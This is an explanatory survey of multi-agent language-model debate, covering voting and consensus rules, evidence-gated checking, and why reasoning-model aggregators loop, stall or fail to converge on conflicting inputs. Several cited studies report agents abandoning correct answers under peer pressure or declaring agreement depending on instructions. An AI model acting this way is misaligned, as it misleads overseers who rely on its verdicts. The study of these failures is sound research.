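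Under these instructions, F blocks D and E, which seems right because F's answer is wrong. It is less clear how the judge should treat "1969" and "July 1969", which could be equivalent in one question and different in another. The prompt leaves the model to decide whether they are equivalent in the context of the question.

Whether agents count as agreeing also depends on how much detail the system extracts from their answers. In the proof example, B and C both reject the proof but blame different lemmas. If the test compares only the verdicts, B and C agree and outvote A. If it also compares the lemmas they blame, all three agents disagree.

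Outside coding tasks, most of the study's debates lasted at most five rounds. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers after seeing one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations. A standard debate ended when the judge found consensus. If the rounds ran out first, the decision passed to the moderator, which had taken no part in the debate and saw only the agents' answers and explanations.

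Only 24.3% of debates ended after one round. Of those, 82.1% gave the right answer, compared with 46.4% of longer debates. Agents are more likely to agree at once on an easy question, so this doesn't show that further rounds do harm. Another 36.7% of debates ran for five rounds or more, though some of these may have reached agreement in the last round without needing the moderator.

The researchers also classified the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They found a "moderator or hierarchy failure" in 42.9% of them, but this category includes cases where a supervisor asked poor questions during the debate. A narrower category, in which the final step chose or formatted the wrong answer despite useful signals from the agents, covers 219 debates, or about 7%. In 55 debates, the group treated different answers as equivalent. The researchers did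 not measure the consensus judge's own error rate, so some debates may have continued only because the judge failed to recognize matching answers.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

A perfect equivalence judge would still leave many runs undecided. Suppose n agents answer independently and each is right with probability p. All of them are right with probability pⁿ. The probability that more than half are right is

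Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. If each agent is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Agents | All right | More than two thirds right | More than half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% | 94% |
| 8 | 17% | 80% | 94% |

Adding agents makes unanimity rarer, even though each new agent is as accurate as the others. Three agents are all wrong in only 0.8% of runs, so a unanimity rule leaves at least 48% of runs undecided. With eight agents, it leaves at least 83% undecided.

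In small groups, the exact wording of a supermajority rule matters. With three agents, "more than two thirds" requires all three to agree, while "at least two thirds" requires only two. With the same agents, the first rule would accept the right answer in 51% of runs and the second in 90%. These thresholds apply to a single question, and keeping verdicts consistent across connected questions still requires higher quotas.

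*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four-of-five agreement with unanimity in a related setting, where a judge model checked the answers to machine-written mathematics problems. For each problem, the judge gave five verdicts, two on the proposed answer and three on altered versions of it, and the problem passed if at least four verdicts were right. On 50 calibration problems, this rule wrongly accepted one problem and wrongly rejected three. Requiring all five verdicts to be right removed the false acceptance but raised false rejections to fourteen.

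A majority rule can fail to reach a decision because of a tie. On a yes-or-no question, eight agents who are each right 80% of the time split four against four in 4.6% of runs. Seven agents cannot tie, and a majority of them is right in 96.7% of runs, compared with 94.4% for eight. Tossing a coin to break ties raises the figure for eight to 96.7%, so the eighth agent does not improve accuracy. Odd-sized groups can also tie if a question has more than two possible answers. For example, five agents might split two, two and one.

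All of these figures assume independent errors, which agents that share a model or training data are unlikely to have. A simple way to see the effect is to suppose that in half the runs the agents are either all right, with probability 80%, or all wrong, and that in the other half they answer independently. Each agent is still right 80% of the time:

| Agents | All right, independent | All right, half shared | Majority right, independent | Majority right, half shared |
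|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 90% | 85% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 94% | 87% |
| 8 | 17% | 48% | 94% | 87% |

Correlation makes unanimity easier to reach but weaker as evidence. With correlation, all three agents are wrong in 10.4% of runs instead of 0.8%. If they also give the same wrong answer, even the strictest agreement test will accept it.

### Voting and consensus in experiments

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision protocols while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three agents with different expert personas, all running the same Llama 3 model, discussed each question for up to five rounds.

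Under the three consensus protocols, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed, depending on the protocol. Under the four voting protocols, the agents voted after the third round. Depending on the protocol, each agent cast one vote, ranked the answers, approved as many answers as it liked, or divided up to 25 points among the answers. A tie led to another round of discussion and another vote. If there was still no decision at the limit, the system used the first agent's answer.

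Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of debates. Agents often approved every answer, which left them all tied. Simple voting failed in only 0.17% of debates and unanimity in 2.67%.

The unanimity figure is lower than the arithmetic above would suggest. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a single 8-billion-parameter agent that reasoned step by step was right 53.1% of the time. Three independent agents of that quality would all be right in about 15% of runs. But these agents read each other's messages before they declared agreement, and consensus debates took only 1.42 rounds on average. The unanimity protocol still scored 54.2% on MMLU, so every agent must have supported most of its wrong answers.

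The table gives average scores with the smaller model. The voting average excludes approval voting, as it does in Kaesberg and colleagues' paper. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
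| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8 points on average, and that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead depends heavily on MuSR. They attribute the gap on MuSR to the small model's failure to follow the prompt, and it disappears with the 70-billion-parameter model. Without MuSR, voting's average lead on reasoning tasks is about 6.7 points, nearly all of it from SQuAD 2.0.

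Small differences in the table may be noise. In a group of three, two agents make up 66.7%, so the "more than 50%" and "more than 66%" rules, read literally, are the same test. Yet the two rules' scores on StrategyQA differ by 3.5 points, which is more than the gap between voting and consensus on MMLU, GPQA or StrategyQA.

Strictness did help with the questions in SQuAD 2.0 that the accompanying text does not answer, where the correct response is to recognise this. Consensus protocols did better than voting on these questions, and unanimity did better than the looser consensus rules. Voting did better when the text contained an answer.

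Later results suggest that the better protocol also depends on the model. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three agents judged whether a legal statement followed from a set of statutes. Consensus beat voting by 3 to 4 percentage points with two models of 30 billion parameters or more, but voting beat consensus by 2 to 4 points with two 8-billion-parameter models. The three test sets total only 264 questions, so 2 points is about five questions.

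The consensus rule required unanimity at first, then relaxed to more than 66% agreement at the turn limit to prevent deadlock. Each question had only two possible answers, so at least two of the three agents always gave the same one, provided that every reply could be read. Counting answers could therefore always satisfy the relaxed rule. On an open-ended question, three agents can give three different answers and fail even the relaxed rule.

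Simple counting is also hard to beat on accuracy. *Debate or Vote* tests debate and majority voting separately on seven language benchmarks and reports that voting alone accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate. With the strongest model in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, taking the most common of three independently sampled answers scored 90.0%, above both debate protocols.

### Requiring evidence before acceptance

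Agreement tests usually give the same weight to an agent that has confirmed an answer and one that has merely found nothing wrong with it. Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, separate the two in AEGIS-D, a system that checks proposed answers to competition mathematics problems. Five agents examine an answer and exchange arguments for up to five rounds. The system accepts the answer only if there is positive evidence for it, a rule they call assessment gating.

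An appendix to *VeRA* describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, as the number of problems and the precision figures match. The five agents all run GPT-5.2 and differ only in their instructions. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one looks at boundary cases and one cross-checks the calculations. Each must classify the answer as supported by evidence, refuted by evidence or, if the reasoning is insufficient, neither. A unanimous vote can end the debate after two full rounds. The system accepts the answer only if at least three agents find it supported.

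This rule fixes the outcome in advance when agents disagree. If two agents support an answer, one refutes it and two are unsure, the system rejects it. A tie can't delay the verdict, but the system can reject a correct answer because too few agents confirmed it.

The test set had 58 correct answers and 137 wrong ones. The table gives averages over three runs, with a single GPT-5.2 judge as the baseline:

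| Measure | Single judge | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that were correct (precision) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every answer classified correctly, out of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The system thus rejected about 36% of the correct answers. The single judge rejected 48%, so the system was more precise than this baseline without reducing coverage. The five agents could use up to 25 model calls for each answer, while the judge used one. After accounting for the effect of repeated checking, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the remaining drop in false acceptances to assessment gating and the agents' different roles.

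Cheng and colleagues found three reasons for the remaining false rejections. Some of the hardest solutions were difficult to check, some agents raised mistaken mathematical objections, and other solutions had mixed evidence and fewer than three supporting agents. More computation might help with the first group, but an agent that raises a mistaken objection has to be corrected. All three groups get the same verdict, so a user who sees only "rejected" can't tell whether the agents refuted the answer or failed to confirm it.

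## Why a reasoning model may not stop when its inputs conflict

Unlike a program that counts votes, an aggregator that is a reasoning model may not finish. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering, and the length of that trace isn't fixed in advance. If the trace continues until the system cuts it off, a single call can end without an answer.

### Inside one aggregator call

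Suppose a reasoning model reads the three checkers' judgments and is told to return only verdicts that are consistent with each other. It might count the votes and find that majorities accept each lemma but reject the proof. It might then write "Wait, let me check the votes again" in its trace. The second count gives the same majorities because the checkers' replies haven't changed.

To get out of the loop, the model has to write something new. It could find an error in the argument for one of the lemmas, side with one checker, or report that the checkers disagree. If it rereads the votes instead, the trace gets longer but the model gets no closer to an answer.

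Every call has a token limit, and the trace and the answer usually both count toward it. The answer comes last, so a trace that uses up the limit leaves no room for it. The system then receives text that breaks off, as agent G's reply did in the equation example.

### Repeating, reconsidering and giving up

Traces of very different kinds can hit the limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, sorted the outputs of reasoning models into four types by counting "reflection episodes", stretches of text that check, revise, challenge or restart an earlier conclusion:

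| Type | What the trace contains | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | One line of argument that leads to an answer | No reflection episodes |
| Effective reflection | Checks and corrections that advance the solution | One to five episodes |
| Excessive reflection | More reconsideration after the model already has a complete candidate solution, with little new information | More than five episodes, but no fixed repeated text |
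| Persistent looping | The same or nearly the same text, over and over | The trace reaches the token limit, and its most repeated phrase is at least twice as frequent as in normal outputs |

The labels don't depend on whether the answer is correct. A trace can show excessive reflection and still end with a correct answer, so excessive reflection becomes a stall only if the model reaches the limit before it answers. Persistent looping, by definition, continues until the limit.

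The five-episode boundary is a convention, and an aggregator comparing eight long proofs could need more than five useful checks. Zhang and colleagues send a case for further review if the number of checks and their usefulness lead to different judgments. Output length alone is also a poor guide. In their data, outputs from tasks that call for reflection averaged 1,528 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 2,702 for the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

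A model can also give up, which this scheme doesn't cover. *LR2Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "give-up moment" when a trace abandons the search and settles for a partial solution or a best guess. Giving up produces an output, so it isn't a stall. It isn't a proper abstention either, because the guess may look like a finished answer.

### Contradictions in puzzles that have a solution

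*LR2Bench* contains 850 puzzles, such as sudokus, crosswords and cryptograms, whose solutions must satisfy many constraints at once. A typical solver assumes a value, reaches a contradiction and goes back to change the assumption. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on them, at temperature zero except for OpenAI's o1 models. They measured the completion ratio, the share of each puzzle for which the model gave any answer, right or wrong. It was 100% for DeepSeek-R1, 96.3% for o1-preview and 65.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview, three reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. It was 42.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training.

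The incomplete responses often repeated similar text until they reached the maximum length. According to Chen and colleagues, this happened mainly when a model encountered a contradiction. It restated the conflicting facts in nearly the same words instead of revising the assumption that had caused the conflict. They also found that models that repeated themselves more completed a smaller share of the puzzles. They measured this correlation, but inferred the link to contradictions from reading individual responses.

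QwQ-32B-Preview, by contrast, repeated itself relatively little but kept trying and rejecting new assumptions without reaching a conclusion. A detector that checks only for repeated text would miss many of these runs.

Chen and colleagues also read 50 cryptogram responses from each of two models. QwQ hit its limit of about 32,000 tokens in 15 of them and gave up with a partial answer in 26. DeepSeek-R1 settled for its most plausible guess in 39. It returned an answer to every cryptogram in the benchmark but fully solved only 4%, so a model that always returns an answer may just give up more readily.

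Each of these puzzles has a solution, so a contradiction means that the model has made a mistake, and backtracking can remove it. But when the agents' replies to an aggregator contradict each other, the contradiction will still be there after every restart.

### Questions that have no answer

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the aggregator's position because its questions can't be answered as they stand. Its four sets contain 50 formulas with undefined variables, 300 school-level questions attached to the wrong story, and 582 word problems and 58 competition problems that each had a necessary fact removed. A model should notice that information is missing and either decline to answer or ask for it.

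The table gives results for the word problems, for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Lengths are average tokens per response.

| Model | Length, complete question | Length, fact removed | Abstained when fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (no reasoning training) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
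| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a fact was missing, and most of them abstained less often than GPT-4o. The exception was o1, which had the highest abstention rate in the table.

Fan and colleagues then split the traces into paragraphs and used GPT-4o to judge whether each one expressed doubt that the question was solvable. Such doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the word problems, on average around the second paragraph, yet the responses ran to about 54 paragraphs. After expressing doubt, the model returned to the question, generated guesses about what the user meant and cast doubt on them. Doubt about solvability appeared in 99.6% of QwQ-32B's responses. That model used words like "perhaps" and "maybe" 94 times per response, compared with 12 times for complete questions.

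The early doubt may not show that the models recognized the questions as unanswerable. Fan and colleagues measured it only on unanswerable questions, so the figures don't show how often the same models doubt answerable ones. A model that routinely doubts whether questions make sense would also score highly.

Models did much better when the fault was obvious. On the questions attached to the wrong story, such as a question about pencils after a story about cookies, DeepSeek-R1 abstained 84.3% of the time and o1 99.0%. DeepSeek-R1 still used almost 2,000 tokens on average to abstain.

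The study is stronger evidence that models waste text than that they stall. An average of 3,246 tokens is long for a school problem but well below the usual limits, and an average doesn't show how many responses reached the limit. The study also tested questions with a missing fact, which is a different problem from the excess information that contradictory replies give a model.

Other experiments do put contradictory statements in the input. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple deductions. Most followed chains of up to 128 steps almost perfectly, but they had trouble detecting contradictory premises. Reasoning-tuned models detected them more often than the others, though still far from reliably, and their success depended on the contradiction's position. A model that misses the contradiction has nothing to recheck and may answer confidently,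 so some conflicts never start a loop.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. Failed explanations took more tokens than successful ones, even after adjusting for the difficulty of each pair. This fits the idea that a model keeps writing when it can't reconcile its inputs, but it doesn't show that the extra text caused the failures.

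### Restarting a trace where it loops

The most detailed study of repeated text comes from Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*. They gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. For each problem they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. These are the results at temperature zero, for models released in 2025:

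| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating the outputs of QwQ-32B, a process called distillation. If they had copied QwQ-32B perfectly, they would loop just as rarely as it does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in what the OpenThinker3 models learned.

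Raising the temperature reduced looping in all nine models and largely eliminated it at the higher settings. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Most models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. With OpenThinker3-1.5B, 51% of responses to the hardest problems looped, compared with 13% for the easiest.

The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". An aggregator could stall in the same way after settling the disagreement, so a missing answer doesn't necessarily mean that the conflict was too hard.

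Pipis and colleagues also tested whether the text at the start of a loop would trap any model that continued it. In one trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that the two letters in a pair stand in alphabetical order. They cut the trace just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it at temperature zero. All five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did, though only some of the teacher's reached the right answer. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained an insight needed for the solution. GPT-5 identified 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1.0 the counts were 32 and 8. This is a single trace, but it shows that the same text can trap one model and not another.

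A second trace resembles the aggregator's problem more closely. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the three remaining digits in even positions to add up to 18. All eight digits add up to 36, so the last digit would have to be 0, which isn't allowed.

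The model noted the contradiction and started the analysis again. It made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times, and left the loop only by making a different mistake. The contradiction came from the model's own error, so a correct recheck would have removed it. An aggregator can recheck correctly and still find a conflict, because the conflict is in its inputs.

### Proposed causes and their support

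Pipis and colleagues propose that a model loops when the next useful step is hard to learn and repeating an earlier step is easy. Suppose that at some point in the training examples the teacher goes back to an earlier step with probability p and otherwise takes the right next step. If the student can't tell the right step from the alternatives, and there are n candidates in all, the probabilities that best fit its training data are

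p for going back, and (1 − p)/n for each candidate.

At temperature zero the model picks the most probable step, so it goes back whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three candidates are enough to make it go back, because 0.7/3 is about 0.23. The teacher would have moved on, since it takes the right step with probability 0.7.

To test this, they trained a small model from scratch to find its way through a network with five branches. The hard step was choosing the branch that led to the goal. At temperature zero, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, which made the choice easier to learn, the looping almost vanished. For an aggregator, recounting the votes would be the easy step and finding the false lemma the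 hard one, but no experiment has tested that comparison.

They also describe a cause that doesn't depend on hard steps. In another version of the task, the model only had to keep trying different branches until it found the goal. It slightly preferred some branches, and it preferred the same ones each time it returned to the junction. At temperature zero it therefore kept choosing those branches, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% with some randomness. Training examples that favored untried branches removed the problem. In the divisibility trace, the model similarly restarts and then makes the same choice.

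Repetition makes a loop harder to leave. Real models become more confident in the next word each time they repeat a passage. In the small model, adding endless loops to one in a thousand training examples was enough to make the probability of going back approach 1 as a loop continued.

The evidence for these mechanisms is good in the small models, where Pipis and colleagues controlled the training data. They retrained some of those models after a reader found a software error. Retraining changed some observations but not the main conclusions. The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Individual traces are consistent with the mechanisms, but Pipis and colleagues accept that other factors probably contribute.

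Fan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may learn to keep trying because its reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct answers in the right format and does little to discourage long responses. They didn't test this directly, but they did show that a model can pick up the habit from another model's responses. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer responses to all questions, especially the unanswerable ones, and abstained less often. In the study by Pipis and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had received a little extra reinforcement learning and looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning, so that training stage, at least, doesn't seem to have increased looping much.

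An experiment also suggests that training can make reconsideration more productive. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 960 traces from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from 2025. Among traces of similar length, the wrong ones recalculated the same numbers more often and contained more phrases such as "which is impossible". The researchers then trained the model to avoid text that led from a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one, and rewarded text that led to a correct one. Adding this to an existing training method raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%.

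The gain is small, and Lee and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether traces ended. Correct traces from their method also contained about twice as many resolved contradictions as those from standard reinforcement learning. A contradiction may therefore be part of useful reasoning, as long as the model does something different afterwards.

### Whether newer models still loop

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five models, including the newer Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on Fan and colleagues' unanswerable questions. Each model looped on at least one question. In the runs that looped, repetition began after about 4,400 tokens on average. Zhang and colleagues write that spontaneous loops are relatively rare and hard to collect in large numbers. Their overall loop rates come mostly from prompts designed to cause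 loops, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use.

Newer models also differ greatly in how much they write. In the experiment on reconciling contradictory statements, GPT-5.6 models used about one sixtieth as many reasoning tokens as Qwen 3.5 models. A shorter trace is less likely to reach a token limit, but token counts don't show how often either family fails to finish. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

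### Tests on conflicting replies

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an aggregator fails to finish because the replies conflict, rather than because the question is hard. Two experiments from 2026 come close to measuring this, and neither suggests that stalls are common when the aggregator can read the agents' reasoning.

*ReSolve* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sampled four solutions to each of 130 competition problems from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model from 2025. If all the readable answers agreed, the system returned that answer. If they disagreed, or if no solution contained an answer, the same model read the solutions and wrote a new one, which it could do up to three times per problem. The input and output of each call had to fit together in a 32,768-token window.

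The aggregator received the written solutions in one condition and only the final answers and their vote counts in the other. Both conditions had the same output limit.

| What the aggregator read | Calls | Calls that hit the limit | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | 51 | 1 | 100 |
| Answers and vote counts only | 65 | 20 | 93 |
| Written solutions, second set of samples | 47 | 0 | 99 |

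With the written solutions, the aggregator hit the limit in only about 1% of calls, even though Yang, Fan and colleagues ran it at a temperature of 0.1, where many of the models in the looping study would have looped often. Without the solutions, it hit the limit in 31% of calls and wrote an average of about 19,300 tokens per call, compared with 10,900 when it had them.

The likely reason is that the model had to solve the problem from scratch when it saw only answers. The 31% may therefore reflect hard problems more than conflict. Several of the calls also concern the same problem, and 6 of the 44 problems that needed the aggregator in the first set had no readable answer, so there was no contradiction to settle. Still, the comparison suggests that an aggregator that receives only verdicts, like the one in the three checkers' table, is at greater risk of not stopping than one that can inspect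 the arguments.

Conflicting or mistaken replies can also make a model stop sooner. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a related model without the thinking mode, 220 sets of four solutions that were all wrong. It wrote 1,737 tokens on average and got 15.5% of the problems right, compared with 8,310 tokens and 27.7% when it solved the same problems without seeing any solutions. More than 84% of its wrong answers matched one of the four it had read. The model seems to have adopted a wrong answer early instead of getting stuck, although Farmanfarmaian cautions that matching answers don't explain the loss of accuracy. A reasoning-trained version sometimes reached the token limit without answering, but that test covered too few problems to estimate how often this happens.

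Missing answers seem to be rare overall in debates between agents, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), software couldn't extract an answer from 764 of 99,744 replies, or 0.77%. The rate was 2.05% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.02% for Claude Haiku. These replies come from debating agents, not an aggregator, and the count includes both formatting errors and unfinished traces.

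A direct test would give one aggregator the same questions with agreeing replies and with contradictory ones, and count how many calls reach the limit in each case. It would also have to vary the instructions. The aggregators in both 2026 experiments were free to choose any answer or write a new one. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* prompts its aggregator to build a corrected solution from the parts it can verify if no reply is fully reliable. An aggregator that must not choose a side has fewer ways to end its trace. The looping studies give reason to expect more stalls under such an instruction, especially from small distilled models at low temperature, but they don't show how many.

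## Why further rounds may not settle the dispute, and how one faulty agent can block it

An aggregator that can't resolve a conflict in one call can ask the agents to reconsider. They revise their replies, and the aggregator checks them again for contradictions. This loop may never produce an answer, even if every call in it finishes normally.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop. Several models, the jurors, independently check a long argument and list its faulty steps. A moderator then picks a juror to speak, giving priority to those in an unresolved disagreement, and asks it to defend or concede a specific point. The juror rereads the argument and replies, and the moderator updates its record of what the group agrees on. The discussion ends if everyone agrees, but it can also end without agreement if a full round brings no new argument of substance,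 if the moderator detects that the jurors are repeating themselves, or if they reach a cap on the number of turns.

The moderator sees neither the problem nor the argument under review, because its designers didn't want it to act as an extra juror. If two jurors dispute step 14, the moderator has only their accounts of that step.

The aggregator can also narrow the question. In *D2MDT* (2026), a system for clinical prediction, a leader model separates what the doctor agents agree on from what they still dispute, and later rounds cover mainly the disputed points. The discussion ends when little disagreement remains or when it reaches a round limit. But the doctor agents reuse the patient data and evidence they already had, so the only new information in each round is the other agents' opinions.

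### Repeating, swapping and replacing a disagreement

Suppose the aggregator returns the three checkers' judgments to them and asks for a second round. These are some of the possible results:

| Round | A rejects | B rejects | C rejects | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | Nothing | Lemma 2 | Lemma 1 | Both lemmas hold, proof invalid |
| Second round, nobody moves | Nothing | Lemma 2 | Lemma 1 | Both lemmas hold, proof invalid |
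| Second round, B and C persuade each other | Nothing | Lemma 1 | Lemma 2 | Both lemmas hold, proof invalid |
| Second round, everyone gives way | Both lemmas | Nothing | Nothing | Both lemmas hold, proof valid |

If B and C persuade each other, they swap positions and every vote count stays the same. If all three agents give way, a majority rule finally produces a consistent result, but a unanimity rule still fails because A has adopted the objections that B and C dropped.

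Current models often keep their positions when they debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran committees of two or three models, including three GPT-5.6 models, on 50 questions about political and social opinions. In 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee, a member chose the same option at the end of the debate as at the start. How much agreement members expressed depended heavily on their instructions. Members told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5–19.3% for members told to stress-test each other's positions. An aggregator that asked the agents whether they agreed, instead of comparing their answers, could therefore treat a dispute as settled when the answers still differed.

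Qian's figures probably overstate how firmly agents hold out in a factual dispute, because opinion questions have no correct answer for an argument to establish, and some members may have agreed from the start. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that on MMLU-Pro, where each question has a right answer, about 10% of two-agent debates that began in disagreement never reached agreement.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 agents random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to converge on one. Most groups succeeded, usually because each agent moved to the group's average. But sometimes two agents kept swapping numbers, so that 20 and 60 became 60 and 20, then 20 and 60 again.

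Both stubborn and obliging agents can fail to agree. If each of two agents moves a fraction w of the way towards the other, every round multiplies the difference between them by 1 − 2w. They agree after one round if w = ½, never move if w = 0, and swap positions every round if w = 1. Chen, Ji and colleagues found that ten obliging agents usually reached agreement, because they moved to where most of the others were. Groups with several stubborn agents could split into clusters that did not merge.

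Two agents can only swap positions if they revise at the same time. *DPBench* tests a similar problem with five agents seated around a table, each needing the two forks beside it to eat. If every agent picks up its left fork at once, nobody can eat. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes when the agents acted simultaneously and in none when they took turns. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated the deadlocks, while one round hardly helped. But taking turns didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of episodes, often because agents kept waiting. These agents compete for forks rather than disagree about a fact, but the results suggest that an aggregator could prevent some swaps by asking one agent at a time to revise.

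Further rounds can also introduce errors. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) finds that agents sometimes abandon correct answers when others disagree, and that some hold out in the first round but give way after the second. An early majority can therefore disappear later, which is why Ruan and colleagues' protocol can require an answer to persist for several rounds before accepting it.

### When the rounds do end in agreement

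Most debates between language models converge. In *MADIAVE* (2025), pairs of agents debating product attributes often agreed after one or two rounds, although some pairs kept changing their answers.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran longer debates among three copies of the same model, testing three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94–99% were unanimous by the twelfth round. In a control condition, where agents reconsidered just as often but without seeing each other's answers, only about 36% of the groups became unanimous. The agents therefore converged mainly because they read each other's replies.

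In shorter debates of three rounds, groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Debate improved accuracy over a vote on the initial answers by only about one percentage point in two of the models, and the gain in the third was too small to distinguish from chance. Groups also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition.

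Many agents also seem to have switched answers before reasoning about the question. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they read the other replies and made them answer immediately. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer already matched the final one in 65.4% of the cases where an agent changed its mind, compared with 22.3% in the control condition.

To measure how much independent evidence remained, they used the formula

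effective number of agents = 3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. With ρ = 0 the group is worth three independent agents, and with ρ = 1 it is worth one. After twelve rounds, on questions the agents had initially disputed, the value was between 1.02 and 1.07.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical exam questions. Before consulting each other, the agents voted unanimously for a wrong answer on 5.4–11.2% of questions, depending on the model. After the full consultation, they did so on 7.7–24.3%. An aggregator can avoid a stall by asking until all the agents agree, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement in the first round.

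Better models may need fewer rounds. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), each of eight models wrote second opinions on difficult medical cases by playing several specialists who reviewed and revised a shared report. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best reports and reached consensus in the fewest rounds.

### A number that matters to nobody

Agents can fail to agree even when none of them has a reason to prefer its own answer. Berdoz and colleagues tested this by giving each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50 and asking the group to settle on one. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, read a summary of the previous round, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

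A run counted as valid agreement if all the honest agents held the same number when the game stopped and one of them had started with that number. Stopping in any other state was invalid, and reaching round 50 was a timeout. The first experiment had no hostile agents. Its 600 runs used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from 2025, in groups of four, eight and sixteen.

| Runs without hostile agents | Valid agreement |
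|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
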